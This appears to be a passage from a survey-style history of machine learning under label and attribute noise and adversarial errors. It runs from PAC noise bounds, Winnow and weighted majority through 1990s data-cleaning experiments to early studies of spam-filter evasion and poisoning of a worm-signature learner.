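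A learner that knows the noise rate η can do better than minimise disagreements. Every real lion has claws, so a fraction η of the lion records lack them. An attribute that some real lions lack is missing from a larger fraction of the records. In 1988 George Shackelford and Dennis Volper gave an efficient method for learning k-DNF formulas that requires the exact noise rate. Sally Goldman and Sloan showed in 1995 that conjunctions are learnable at any noise rate below one half, even if the rate is unknown, as long as it is the same for every attribute.

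Goldman and Sloan found that random attribute noise is nearly as harmful as malicious errors if the noise rate may differ between attributes. Suppose that the target is either "x1" or "x2", that the two attributes randomly differ in 20 per cent of instances, and that the noise flips only the target attribute, in a random 20 per cent of examples. Whichever attribute is the target, each recorded attribute matches the label 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other, so a learner cannot identify the target from the data. The two targets disagree on 20 per cent of instances, and any hypothesis will be wrong on at least half of these for one of the targets, which is an error of at least 10 per cent.

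### Which power does the damage

Control over the labels or the timing does little harm by itself. A small error rate is enough to make the learner fail when the errors can outnumber or look like the genuine evidence about a rare kind of instance. An adversary can cause this by fabricating instances or by choosing which genuine ones to mislabel, and attribute noise can cause it by chance.

| Source of errors | Highest rate a learner can survive |
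|---|---|
| Random label flips | any rate below 1/2 |
| Label flips at times fixed in advance | any rate below 1/2 |
| Adversary chooses labels on random turns | any rate below 1/2 |
| Random attribute errors, same rate for all attributes (conjunctions) | any rate below 1/2 |
| Random attribute errors, unknown and unequal rates | below 2ε |
| Adversary replaces whole examples on random turns | below ε/(1 + ε) |
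| Adversary chooses which examples to mislabel | below about ε/2 |

These are limits on information, for the worst distribution and for hypotheses with fixed labels. A polynomial-time learner may tolerate much less noise. The adversary in the last row never alters an instance, yet he needs only about half the error rate of one who can replace whole examples but must wait for his turns. Changing labels is therefore enough to reach the floor of 2η under nasty noise.

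## Adversarial sequences and learning without a correct target

In all the models so far, most examples are genuine draws from a fixed distribution, and the learner relies on that majority. Other researchers assumed no distribution. In *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, Littlestone (1988) let an adversary choose every instance and their order. The learner has no separate training phase. In each trial it receives an instance, predicts the label and then finds out whether the prediction was right. Its performance is measured by a *mistake bound*, a limit on the number of wrong predictions it makes on any sequence of instances. Littlestone credits Barzdin and Freivald with essentially the same model in 1972.

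He gave the adversary no control over the labels, which had to agree with a single target from a known class.

### The halving algorithm

Suppose the class contains N concepts. The learner lists them all, predicts whatever the majority of the list predicts, and after each trial deletes the concepts that were wrong. Every mistake removes at least half the list, and the target always stays on it, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 19 for a million concepts.

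The bound does not restrict when the mistakes occur. An adversary can repeat one familiar instance a million times before presenting a new one, so a long run of correct predictions is no evidence that the learner has found the target.

Some classes are much harder to learn when the examples don't come from a fixed distribution. For example, the rules that accept every number below some cut-off have VC dimension 1, so a PAC learner needs few examples however many cut-offs there are. But if there are 2²⁰ possible cut-offs, an adversary can force 20 mistakes. The adversary presents the middle number, declares the prediction wrong, and continues in the half of the range that is still consistent with the answers so far. Littlestone proved that the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force in this way equals the best possible mistake bound for the class. This number is now called the *Littlestone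 dimension*.

Any learner with a mistake bound can be turned into a PAC learner by running it on random examples and letting it change its hypothesis only after a mistake. The mistake bound limits how often the hypothesis can change, and a hypothesis that makes no mistakes on a long enough run of random examples is probably accurate.

### Winnow with correct and incorrect data

The halving algorithm has to store every concept in the class. Littlestone's algorithm Winnow stores one number per attribute. It learns disjunctions such as "is venomous, or has claws, or has tusks", in which k of the n attributes matter. In its first version, Winnow1, it works as follows:

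1. Give every attribute a weight of 1.
2. Add up the weights of the attributes that the instance has, and predict "positive" if the total exceeds n/2.
3. After missing a positive instance, double the weights of the attributes it has.
4. After a false alarm, set the weights of the attributes the instance has to zero.

With correct labels, a false alarm never touches a relevant attribute, because an instance with a relevant attribute is positive. Each missed positive doubles at least one relevant weight, and no weight above n/2 ever doubles, so each relevant weight doubles at most log₂ n times. There are therefore at most k log₂ n missed positives. Each of them adds at most n/2 to the total weight, which starts at n, and each false alarm removes at least n/2. False alarms can thus outnumber missed positives by at most two, and the mistake bound is

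2k log₂ n + 2.

When only three of 1,000 attributes matter, Winnow1 makes at most 61 mistakes. *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow* (Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer, 1997) showed that an adversary can force the basic Perceptron to make 5,989 mistakes on the same problem. The Perceptron is an older algorithm that adds to its weights instead of multiplying them. Winnow also did clearly better in the paper's simple experiments on random data, so its advantage does not depend on an adversary.

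A single false label can cause Winnow1 to make an unlimited number of mistakes. Suppose it correctly predicts that a viper is dangerous, and the adversary replies "harmless". Winnow1 sets the weight of "is venomous" to zero, and doubling can never raise it again. The adversary can then keep presenting an animal whose only attribute is venom, and Winnow1 will be wrong every time. Valiant's deletion procedure has the same weakness. Littlestone pointed out the problem and recommended a second version, Winnow2, which divides the weights after a false alarm by the same factor it uses to increase them, so later examples can raise them again.

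Auer and Warmuth, in *Tracking the best disjunction*, measure bad data in *attribute errors*, the number of attributes that would have to change for the target to fit the labels. If a sheep has the label "dangerous", one change is enough, since giving it claws would make the label correct. If an animal with venom, claws and tusks has the label "harmless", all three have to go. A single false label can therefore count as up to k attribute errors. For one setting of Winnow2, Auer and Warmuth proved a bound of

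3.9k ln n + 3.4A + 1.6

mistakes, where A is the total number of attribute errors. With ten false labels in the example with 1,000 attributes, A is at most 30 and the bound is 184. The number of mistakes grows in proportion to the errors, and the algorithm does not need to know k or A in advance.

### Weighted majority

With full control of the labels as well, an adversary can declare every prediction of a deterministic learner wrong. The learner can then only hope to do about as well as the best of some set of rules on the same sequence. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, proved such a guarantee for any pool of N predictors, which later authors call *experts*. An expert may be a fixed rule or another learning algorithm. The master algorithm works as follows:

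1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Add up the weights of the experts who predict 1 and of those who predict 0, and predict with the heavier side.
3. After a wrong prediction, halve the weight of every expert who was wrong.

The table follows four weather forecasters over three dry days.

| Day | Who predicts rain | Weight for rain | Weight for dry | Weights of A, B, C, D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
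| 1 | A, B, C | 3 | 1 | ½, ½, ½, 1 |
| 2 | A, D | 1½ | 1 | ¼, ½, ½, ½ |
| 3 | A, B | ¾ | 1 | unchanged |

The halving algorithm would have dropped A, B and C after the first day and D after the second, leaving nobody to consult on the third. Weighted majority still has all four and now predicts correctly.

To derive the bound, let M be the number of mistakes the master algorithm makes and m the number the best expert makes. The total weight starts at N. Whenever the master is wrong, experts with at least half the total weight were wrong too, and they lose half their weight. The total therefore falls to at most three quarters of its previous value, and after M mistakes it is at most N(3/4)ᴹ. The best expert alone still has a weight of at least (1/2)ᵐ. It follows that (1/2)ᵐ ≤ N(3/4)ᴹ, and taking logarithms gives

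M ≤ (m + log₂ N) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log₂ N).

If there are 16 experts and the best one makes 10 mistakes, the bound is 33.7, so the algorithm makes at most 33 mistakes. The proof does not use probability.

If each expert is a concept from a class, m is the number of labels that contradict the best concept. For the 166 million disjunctions of three attributes out of 1,000, the bound with ten false labels is 89 mistakes, about half the bound for Winnow2. But the learner must update 166 million weights instead of 1,000.

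An adversary might also exploit the algorithm's memory by making a good expert look bad for a long time. After an expert's weight has been halved a thousand times, the others may have to make about as many mistakes before it has much influence again. Littlestone and Warmuth prevent this by not reducing any weight that is below a fixed fraction of the average. If the best expert changes over the sequence, each change then adds roughly a constant times log N mistakes.

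A gentler penalty brings the factor of 2.41 closer to 2 but makes the log N term larger. No deterministic learner can achieve a factor below 2. Littlestone and Warmuth's adversary picks an instance on which two concepts disagree and presents it 2m + 1 times, each time declaring the learner's prediction wrong. The learner therefore makes 2m + 1 mistakes, while one of the two concepts makes at most m.

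### Randomised predictions

This adversary succeeds because he can foresee the prediction. In Littlestone and Warmuth's randomised version, the learner predicts 1 with a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by experts that predict 1. In every trial, it multiplies the weight of each wrong expert by a number β below 1. The adversary may know all the weights and earlier predictions, but he must fix the label before the learner randomly chooses its prediction.

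If experts with a share p of the weight are wrong, the learner errs with probability p, and the total weight falls by the factor 1 − (1 − β)p, which is at most e^(−(1−β)p). Comparing the total with the best expert's weight as before gives an expected number of mistakes of at most

(ln N + m ln(1/β)) / (1 − β).

The table shows the bounds for 16 experts.

| Version | Best expert errs 10 times | Best expert errs 1,000 times |
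|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, β = 0.5 | 33 | 2,419 |
| Deterministic, β = 0.9 | 74 | 2,108 |
| Randomised, β = 0.5 | 19.4 | 1,392 |
| Randomised, β = 0.9 | 38.3 | 1,081 |

On a long sequence with a small penalty, the randomised learner does almost as well as the best expert. Littlestone and Warmuth also report Vladimir Vovk's different rule for choosing the probability, which exactly halves the deterministic bound, to 16.9 in the first case.

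The gap between the learner and the best expert later became known as *regret*. Freund, Haussler and colleagues measured performance by this gap and assumed nothing about how the sequence arises. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) establishes how small the gap can be. If the best rule in a class of Littlestone dimension d makes k mistakes, the best randomised learner makes k mistakes plus a term of order √(kd) + d, while the best deterministic learner makes 2k plus lower-order terms.

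Mathematicians were comparing strategies with the best fixed choice in hindsight before computational learning theory existed. James Hannan proved in 1957 that a player in a repeated game can randomise to earn, on average, nearly as much as the best single move would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out which success rates a randomised predictor of zeros and ones can guarantee on every possible sequence.

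### Rewards chosen by an adversary

The weighted majority algorithm receives every expert's result after each trial. In 1995 Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire studied the problem without this information. They considered a gambler in a rigged casino who plays one of K slot machines in each round and sees only what that machine pays. Mathematicians had studied this *bandit problem* for decades on the assumption that each machine pays at random from a fixed distribution. Auer and his colleagues let an adversary set all the payoffs.

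The gambler again keeps a weight for each machine and chooses at random, usually in proportion to the weights. In a small share of rounds he chooses uniformly, so that no machine goes unobserved for long. He divides each payoff by the probability he had of choosing that machine. If the probability was 0.1 and the machine pays 1, he credits it with 10, and he credits the machines he didn't play with 0. On average the credit equals the true payoff, so he can update the weights almost as if he had seen every machine's payoff.

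In the 1995 version, the gambler's average shortfall per round against the best single machine shrank at least as fast as T^(−1/3) over T rounds. The 2002 journal version improved this to T^(−1/2), the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor in K, the number of machines. The adversary can still make every machine pay badly, in which case both the gambler and anyone who stayed with one machine would earn little.

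### Agnostic learning

The same kind of comparison also entered the PAC model. In 1992 David Haussler dropped the assumption that a target in the class labels the examples. Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie developed the idea in a paper of the same year, with a journal version in 1994, under the name *agnostic learning*. Examples still come independently from a fixed distribution, but it is now a distribution over pairs of instance and label, and it may be anything at all. Let opt be the lowest disagreement rate that any concept in the class achieves on this distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a hypothesis whose disagreement rate is at most

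opt + ε.

This is equivalent to letting an adversary choose the labels. Any joint distribution of instances and labels can arise if the best concept labels every instance and an adversary then changes the labels of a fraction opt of the examples. The adversary may concentrate the changes on any kind of instance. Under Sloan's noise, by contrast, the correct label remains the majority label for every kind of instance.

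Agnostic learning needs only a moderate amount of data. Minimising disagreements succeeds with the number of examples that Angluin and Laird's bound gives for η = 0, about 5,100 for conjunctions over 20 variables with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

Computation is a far greater obstacle. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie showed that an efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions would also solve a problem Valiant had left open, learning DNF formulas with many long terms from correctly labelled examples. Suppose the target has ten terms and half the examples are positive. Every positive example satisfies at least one term, so some term accepts at least a tenth of the positive examples and no negative ones. Used alone, this term is wrong on at most 45 per cent of all examples, so an agnostic learner with ε = 0.02 must find a hypothesis that is wrong on at most 47 per cent. Boosting can then combine many such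 hypotheses into an accurate one. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for learning DNF formulas from random examples under arbitrary distributions.

In 2009 Vitaly Feldman, Venkatesan Guruswami, Prasad Raghavendra and Yi Wu proved that, even if some conjunction fits 99 per cent of a sample, it is NP-hard to find a linear separator that fits 51 per cent. Their theorem applies to learners that must output a linear separator and handle arbitrary distributions. As with malicious errors, most of the efficient agnostic learners known for such classes rely on assumptions about the instances.

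### Relative guarantees and false labels

Both the mistake bounds with experts and the agnostic criterion measure performance on the labels the learner receives, including the false ones. Suppose vipers make up 5 per cent of animals and an adversary labels all of them "harmless". If the class contains a rule that classifies vipers as harmless and every other animal correctly, that rule fits the data perfectly, and an agnostic learner should choose it or something close to it. The learner then meets the agnostic criterion, although it may be wrong about every viper. Kearns and Li had instead required a hypothesis that is accurate on clean data.

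A relative guarantee does imply something about clean data when few labels are false. Suppose that a target in the class is correct and that an adversary has falsified a fraction η of the labels. The target disagrees with a fraction η of the data, so an agnostic learner's hypothesis disagrees with at most η + ε. The hypothesis can differ from the target only where it disagrees with the received label or where that label is false. Its true error is therefore at most

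2η + ε.

Apart from ε, this equals the lower bound on error for fixed labels under nasty noise, so in the worst case an agnostic learner loses almost no accuracy by treating the false labels as genuine.

The same addition works for sequences. With 16 experts, one of them perfect on the true labels, and 1,000 false labels, the randomised learner with β = 0.9 is expected to make 1,081 mistakes on the received labels and at most 2,081 on the true ones. Over 100,000 trials, that is an error rate of about 2 per cent on the true labels. This rate applies only to the instances the adversary chose to present, because no distribution connects them to any others.

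### Lies in answers to a learner's questions

In other models, the learner asks questions. In a *membership query*, it picks an instance and asks for the label. In an *equivalence query*, it proposes a hypothesis and receives confirmation or a counterexample. Littlestone showed that equivalence queries and mistake bounds are almost interchangeable, since every mistake supplies a counterexample. A learner that makes at most M mistakes can therefore identify the target with M + 1 equivalence queries.

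In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (1997), Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues let an adversary answer membership queries falsely. They were partly responding to a practical failure reported by Lang and Baum in 1992. An algorithm for recognising handwritten digits kept asking people about blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, and the people answered very inconsistently.

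In their model, the adversary chooses a set of instances to lie about and always gives the same answer about the same instance. The learner therefore gains nothing by repeating a question, unlike in the Rényi–Ulam game. The number of instances in the set plus their total length can be at most L, and the learner's running time may grow polynomially with L. Answers to equivalence queries are always true. The learner must identify the target exactly, including on the instances the adversary lied about.

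The truthful counterexamples make this possible. If a counterexample contradicts an earlier answer, the learner knows that the answer was a lie and what the correct label is. Angluin and colleagues also observed that the false answers describe the target with a finite list of exceptions. Some classes can include such exceptions without growing much. A decision tree, for instance, can handle one more exception by adding a branch. They proved that for every class with this property, including decision trees and finite automata, if a learner can identify the target in polynomial time with truthful answers, it can also do so with malicious ones. They gave a separate algorithm for DNF formulas without negated variables, which lack the property.

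## Experiments with corrupted training data before 2000

Mistake bounds and tolerable error rates describe the worst case. Other researchers corrupted real data sets at random and measured how much accuracy a program lost, to find out what ordinary errors do. J. Ross Quinlan had published work of this kind by 1983, two years before Valiant introduced his adversary.

### Noise in Quinlan's decision trees

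A decision tree classifies an object by a series of questions about its attributes. Quinlan's program ID3 starts with the question that gives the most information about the class (which theorists call the label). It divides the training objects into groups by the answer, then repeats both steps within each group until every group contains a single class.

In *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986), Quinlan used a set of 14 objects to show how easily errors in the training data upset decision tree induction. The correct tree has 8 nodes. If one object has the wrong class, the smallest tree that fits the data has 12. An error in an attribute can also give two objects of different classes the same description, and then no tree can classify both correctly.

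The program therefore needs a rule for when to stop testing attributes. This is difficult because even an attribute with random values nearly always seems informative, since chance rarely spreads the classes evenly over its values. Quinlan first tried requiring a minimum gain in information, but a threshold high enough to exclude irrelevant attributes also excluded relevant ones. A chi-square test worked better. With this test, the program uses an attribute only if it can reject, with about 99 per cent confidence, the hypothesis that the attribute is unrelated to the class. If it has to stop at a group with mixed classes, it assigns the more common class to the whole group. The test did not reduce accuracy on clean data.

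Quinlan measured the effect of noise on a chess task with 551 objects, 39 yes-or-no attributes and a correct tree of about 150 nodes. He corrupted the whole set, built a tree from it, then corrupted a fresh copy of the original set and counted the tree's errors on that copy. He did this twenty times for each noise level. A level of 10 per cent means each value has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one. With two possible values, the random value matches the original half the time, so only 5 per cent of the values end up wrong.

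| Noise level | Error, noise in one attribute | Error, noise in all attributes | Error, noise in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 11.9% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 18.9% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 27.8% | 9.9% |
| 40% | 7.6% | 30.3% | 18.1% |
| 70% | 9.9% | 25.9% | 27.2% |
| 100% | 10.8% | 25.9% | 49.6% |

The first column is for the attribute in which noise did the most harm. Sloan's remark that Quinlan had found attribute errors less harmful than label errors fits this column but not the next. The comparison with all attributes is uneven, though, because at the 5 per cent level only 2.5 per cent of the objects have a wrong class, while about 63 per cent have at least one wrong attribute.

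Errors in the class raised the tree's error roughly in proportion. Up to a noise level of 30 per cent, the tree's error was close to the share of classes that were actually wrong. Quinlan tested the tree on the objects he had built it from, so looking up each object in a list of the 551 corrupted classes would have been about as accurate. (This assumes that he counted errors against the true classes. He must have done so, because at the 70 per cent level 35 per cent of freshly corrupted classes would be wrong, and no tree could be expected to disagree with only 27.2 per cent of them.) A learner can in theory average out random label noise if it has enough data, but a tree of 150 nodes has about 75 leaves, with only about seven objects in each.

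With noise in all attributes, the error rises to about 30 per cent and then falls as the noise increases. Quinlan traced the fall to the chi-square test. At the highest noise levels, no attribute passes the test, so the program always predicts the more common class, which is wrong about 26 per cent of the time, judging from the table. At middle levels, some attributes still pass, although they hardly help to classify new objects. The program's predictions are then close to random guesses made in the same proportions as the classes. With a 74 to 26 split, such guesses would be wrong 2 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 38 per cent, of the time.

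Missing values did less harm than wrong ones. When Quinlan replaced 10 per cent of all attribute values with "unknown", in both the training and the test objects, the trees classified nearly 90 per cent of objects correctly. With random values at the same level, they misclassified 18.9 per cent.

### Clean training data and noisy tests

Quinlan also built a correct tree from clean data and used it to classify objects with noisy attributes. At the higher noise levels, this tree did worse than imperfect trees built from similarly noisy data. He concluded that cleaning the attributes in a training set is pointless if the same attributes will be just as noisy when the tree is in use.

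In Sloan's example of lions and horses, faulty records of claws made "is large" fit the labels better than the correct rule, "is large and has claws". Sloan judged hypotheses on accurate descriptions, so he considered a learner that picks "is large" to have failed. But if the records stay just as faulty after training, "is large" will make fewer mistakes than the correct rule. Kearns and Li's insistence on clean test data suits a fault that ends with training, such as a bad textbook, much better than it suits a permanently faulty sensor.

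This argument applies only to attributes. A program doesn't receive the label when it classifies a new object, so training it on wrong labels has no benefit. Much of the 1990s work on cleaning training data dealt with labels.

### Removing suspicious examples

Isabelle Guyon, Nada Matić, Vladimir Vapnik and others at AT&T Bell Laboratories worked on programs that read handwriting. Large collections of handwritten characters contain wrong labels and illegible scrawls. To find them, Matić, Guyon and colleagues (1992), in *Computer Aided Cleaning of Large Databases for Character Recognition*, had a computer pick out the characters that were most surprising given the learner's predictions, and a person inspect them. Guyon, Matić and Vapnik divided the task the same way in later work. A digit may be surprising because someone has labelled a 7 as a 1, or because the writer forms a 7 in an unusual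 way. The mislabelled digit should be removed, but the unusual 7 is among the most useful examples in the collection.

John (1995), in *Robust Decision Trees*, left the decision to the computer. Unlike Kearns and Li, he drew openly on robust statistics and cited Huber. One of his examples is a record of telephone calls in Belgium from 1950 to 1973. For six of those years, someone had entered the total minutes instead of the number of calls, which ruins an ordinary straight-line fit.

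John started from C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3. C4.5 grows a full tree and then prunes it, replacing a branch with a single leaf when this lowers the estimated error. Often a few odd examples have caused the branch to grow, and the pruned tree misclassifies them. John saw no reason to let these examples go on influencing the questions higher up in the tree. His program, Robust-C4.5, works as follows:

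1. Build a tree from the training data and prune it.
2. Remove every training example that the pruned tree misclassifies.
3. Repeat with the remaining data until the tree classifies all of it correctly.

On 21 public databases, average accuracy rose only slightly, from 84.4 per cent with C4.5 to 84.9 per cent with Robust-C4.5, but the trees were on average 29 per cent smaller. On a German database of loan applications, the average tree shrank from 150 nodes to 31, and accuracy rose from 73.1 to 75.1 per cent. The statistician Trevor Hastie suggested that C4.5 prunes too little and that Robust-C4.5 gives it a second chance to prune. John repeated the comparison with two other pruning settings and found much the same pattern.

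John added no errors to the data, so the experiment can't show how many of the discarded examples were wrong. None were wrong in the tic-tac-toe database, where the positions are correctly labelled but hard for a tree to learn, and accuracy there fell from 86.2 to 83.2 per cent. John had expected such cases. He quotes Daniel Bernoulli, who warned in 1777 that a rejected observation might be the one that would have best corrected the others.

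### Filtering by vote

Carla Brodley and Mark Friedl encountered mislabeled training data in their work with satellite data. They wanted to classify land by type, such as forest, grassland or tundra, but three existing world maps agreed on only about 20 per cent of the Earth's land surface. Their paper *Identifying and Eliminating Mislabeled Training Instances* (1996) presented an early version of their method, and *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999) tested the method on five data sets.

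John's program checks examples with a tree built from those same examples. Brodley and Friedl split the training data into four parts and checked each part with classifiers trained on the other three. They used a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar example) and a linear machine (which extends linear separators to several classes). The *majority filter* discards an example if at least two of the three classifiers predict a different label from the one given. The *consensus filter* discards it only if all three do.

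If each of three classifiers independently misclassifies 20 per cent of correctly labelled examples, the consensus filter discards 0.8 per cent (0.2³) of the good examples and the majority filter discards 10.4 per cent. If each classifier also misses 20 per cent of wrong labels, the consensus filter keeps 48.8 per cent (1 − 0.8³) of the bad examples and the majority filter keeps 10.4 per cent.

To test the filters, Brodley and Friedl asked experts which classes people tend to confuse, such as grassland and wooded grassland. They then switched labels at random between those classes, but only in the training data. At a nominal noise rate of 20 per cent, about 435 of the 3,063 land-cover examples had a false label. The last column gives the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the examples left after filtering.

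| Filter | Examples discarded | False labels caught | False labels left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 435 | 76.5% |
| consensus | 446 | 253 | 182 | 82.8% |
| majority | 895 | 357 | 78 | 85.0% |

Accuracy without added noise was 87.3 per cent, so the majority filter recovered most of the loss, even though well over half of the examples it discarded still had their original labels. Some of those labels may also have been wrong. The majority filter generally did better than the consensus filter at high noise rates, and Brodley and Friedl concluded that, in these data sets, keeping a mislabelled example did more harm than discarding a correctly labelled one. They recommended the consensus filter when data were scarce.

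They also tested whether a vote among the three classifiers could replace filtering. On images of country roads with a nominal noise rate of 40 per cent, a vote among classifiers trained on the unfiltered data was 67.7 per cent accurate. A single decision tree trained after majority filtering reached 77.4 per cent, and filtering followed by a vote reached 79.5 per cent.

### Where filtering stopped helping

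In their abstract, Brodley and Friedl report significant gains at noise levels of up to 30 per cent, but the detailed results vary between data sets. The final classifier in this table is whichever of the three was most accurate on the original data, except for the fires data set, where it is a decision tree. The noise rates are nominal.

| Data set | No noise, no filter | 20% noise, no filter | 20% noise, majority filter | 40% noise, no filter | 40% noise, majority filter |
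|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cover | 87.3% | 76.5% | 85.0% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| Credit applications | 83.5% | 78.4% | 83.5% | 72.6% | 74.0% |
| Road images | 80.0% | 68.2% | 80.3% | 59.0% | 77.4% |
| Outdoor scenes | 96.2% | 86.1% | 93.5% | 76.5% | 89.0% |
| Fire severity | 62.0% | 60.1% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 71.4% |

On the credit data, Brodley and Friedl found that filtering stopped helping this classifier at noise rates of 30 per cent and above. At 40 per cent, the consensus filter gave a lower accuracy than no filter, 70.7 per cent. They thought that too few good examples were left to build a working filter. The credit data supplied only about 620 training examples. Angluin and Laird's bound is consistent with this explanation. With two classes, it requires 2.8 times as many examples at an error rate of 20 per cent as with perfect labels, and 25 times as many at 40 per cent.

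The rule that nobody can learn once half the labels are wrong applies to two classes, and the road images have nine. At the nominal rate of 40 per cent, 52.5 per cent of their labels were actually false, yet the filtered tree lost less than three percentage points of accuracy. Foliage, by far the largest class, exchanged labels with four others, so "foliage" may well have remained the most common label for foliage examples.

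The improvement on fire severity is misleading. The task was to grade each day in a region of Australia from 1, for no fire, to 8, for a severe one. Even without added noise, the majority filter cut the fire days in the training data from 972 to about 49 and kept most of the days without fire. A tree trained on the filtered data predicts "no fire" almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 62.0 to 70.6 per cent because roughly 70 per cent of days have no fire. Kearns and Li guard against this by limiting the error on positive and negative examples separately.

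### Random noise as the standard test

By 1998 random label noise had, in Kearns's words, "become a common paradigm for experimental machine learning research". He made no such claim for malicious errors. Quinlan, John, and Brodley and Friedl tested errors that were random or already present in the data, not malicious ones. It is uncertain whether anyone else ran an experiment with malicious errors before 2000.

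Experimenters had practical reasons to prefer random noise. They could add it with a few lines of code and test every program with the same noise. A malicious adversary needs a strategy, and the most damaging strategy depends on the learner. Theorists also had fewer algorithms to offer for testing against an adversary. Kearns noted that researchers had had "considerably less success" in finding efficient algorithms when errors could affect the instance as well as the label.

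The results for filters do not apply to adversarial errors. Brodley and Friedl's case for using several classifiers assumes that label errors are unrelated to the model the learner is fitting, but Kearns and Li's adversary may choose errors with that model in mind. Suppose that a training set of 1,000 animals includes 20 vipers, all correctly labelled "dangerous", and that an adversary adds 30 vipers labelled "harmless". A classifier that follows the majority label for vipers will call them harmless. If two of the three classifiers do so, the majority filter discards the 20 correctly labelled vipers and keeps the 30 mislabelled ones.

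## From error models to attacks on working systems

Experimenters in the 1990s added errors at random, and the adversary in the theorems aimed only to make the learner fail. By 2004, many email filters learned from examples which words suggest spam, and spammers split suspicious words with punctuation and added innocent ones to get their messages through. Over the next eight years, computer scientists began to model an attacker who wants a particular result and will spend only limited resources to get it.

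### Evading a spam filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier is naive Bayes, which in effect scores each word by how strongly it suggests spam and labels an email as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose that an advertisement exceeds the threshold by 5 and that "linguistics", "syntax" and "workshop" each score −2. Adding all three gets the email through. Each added word costs the spammer something, so he looks for the cheapest way to get the email through and gives up if it costs more than the email would earn him.

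In one experiment, Dalvi and colleagues used the archive of a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam emails and 2,412 legitimate ones. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam emails. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each email, it missed all 481. They then built a filter designed to account for such disguises. For each email that looks legitimate, it estimates the probability that the spammer produced it by altering a different email. This filter missed 93 spam emails and blocked no legitimate ones.

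That filter works because the spammer behaves as it predicts. When both sides kept adapting, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The words the spammer added became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate email and the spammer dropped them. The filter then began treating them as signs of legitimate email again, and the spammer went back to using them.

Kearns and Li's model excludes this kind of attack, now called evasion, because their adversary cannot alter the instances the hypothesis later classifies. Dalvi and colleagues instead exclude tampering with the training data, and they assume that the spammer knows every score in the filter.

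In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) thought this last assumption unrealistic and asked what a spammer could find out by sending test messages to an account behind the filter and checking which ones arrive. The attacker becomes a learner who makes membership queries, and the filter is the concept he is trying to learn. He doesn't have to learn all of it, since he only needs one message that passes and serves him nearly as well as the best one that would.

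For filters that add up word scores, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can find a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a polynomial number of queries and without fully learning how the filter works. This is slightly surprising, because they also showed that determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-hard.

They tested the method on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, which the recipients had sorted by hand. The table gives median results for a naive Bayes filter.

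| Words the attacker can try | Words changed | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 English words | 23 | 261,000 |
| The 1,000 most common of these | 34 | 25,000 |

In the worst run, the attacker changed 50 per cent more words than necessary. The medians exclude the 16 per cent of runs in which he never found a single change that altered the verdict. An email provider might well notice 25,000 test messages to one account. But Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected a spammer with some knowledge of filters to need far fewer.

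### Misleading a worm detector

A filter that keeps learning from new messages also lets an attacker add to its training data. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) studies this problem for programs that learn to recognise computer worms. A worm spreads by sending copies of itself to vulnerable computers. Its author can make every copy look different, but each must contain certain strings of bytes to exploit the vulnerability. Polygraph, an earlier system built by Newsome and colleagues, searches captured copies for these strings.

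One version of Polygraph keeps the strings that occur in every captured copy of a worm and blocks any traffic that contains all of them. This is essentially Valiant's deletion procedure for conjunctions, so if the copies are labelled correctly, its only errors are worms it lets through.

The worm's author can exploit this by adding optional strings to most copies. If every captured copy happens to contain one of these strings, Polygraph makes it part of the signature, and later copies without it escape detection. Every captured copy is correctly labelled as a worm. Newsome and colleagues call an adversary who deceives with correctly labelled examples "delusive".

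Suppose that there are α optional strings and that each copy contains each of them with probability p. After s captured copies, about αpˢ of the strings have occurred every time and are in the signature. A new copy contains all of these with probability p to the power αpˢ, so the expected share of worms that escape is

1 − p^(αpˢ).

Newsome and colleagues show that an attacker who expects s captured copies does best by setting p to e^(−1/s). The table applies their formula to 400 optional strings.

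| Captured copies | Worms that escape, p = 0.995 | Worms that escape, best p for that number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 70% | 77% |
| 500 | 15% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 14% |

In an outbreak, delay matters more than final accuracy. Newsome and colleagues describe a worm that normally infected 0.5 per cent of vulnerable computers before Polygraph could stop it. With attacks of this kind, it infected 33 per cent.

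PAC learning theory already accounts for this delay. If the worm's author chooses the best p, holding the escape rate to a small ε takes about α/(eε) captured copies, or roughly 1,400 for 400 strings and an escape rate of 10 per cent. Conjunctions over α attributes have VC dimension α, and any PAC learner needs on the order of α/ε examples against the worst distribution. The worm's author has created a distribution close to that one. Valiant's guarantee still holds, but it allows the learner more examples than anyone can reasonably collect while a worm is spreading.

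Newsome and colleagues write that formal proofs about learning tend to assume random features or a helpful teacher, whereas a worm detector has a "malicious teacher". Littlestone's mistake bounds assume neither, and his adversary, like the malicious teacher, has to deceive with correctly labelled examples. Such an adversary could make Polygraph's learner miss one worm for each optional string, since each miss may remove only one string from the signature.

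### Classifying attacks

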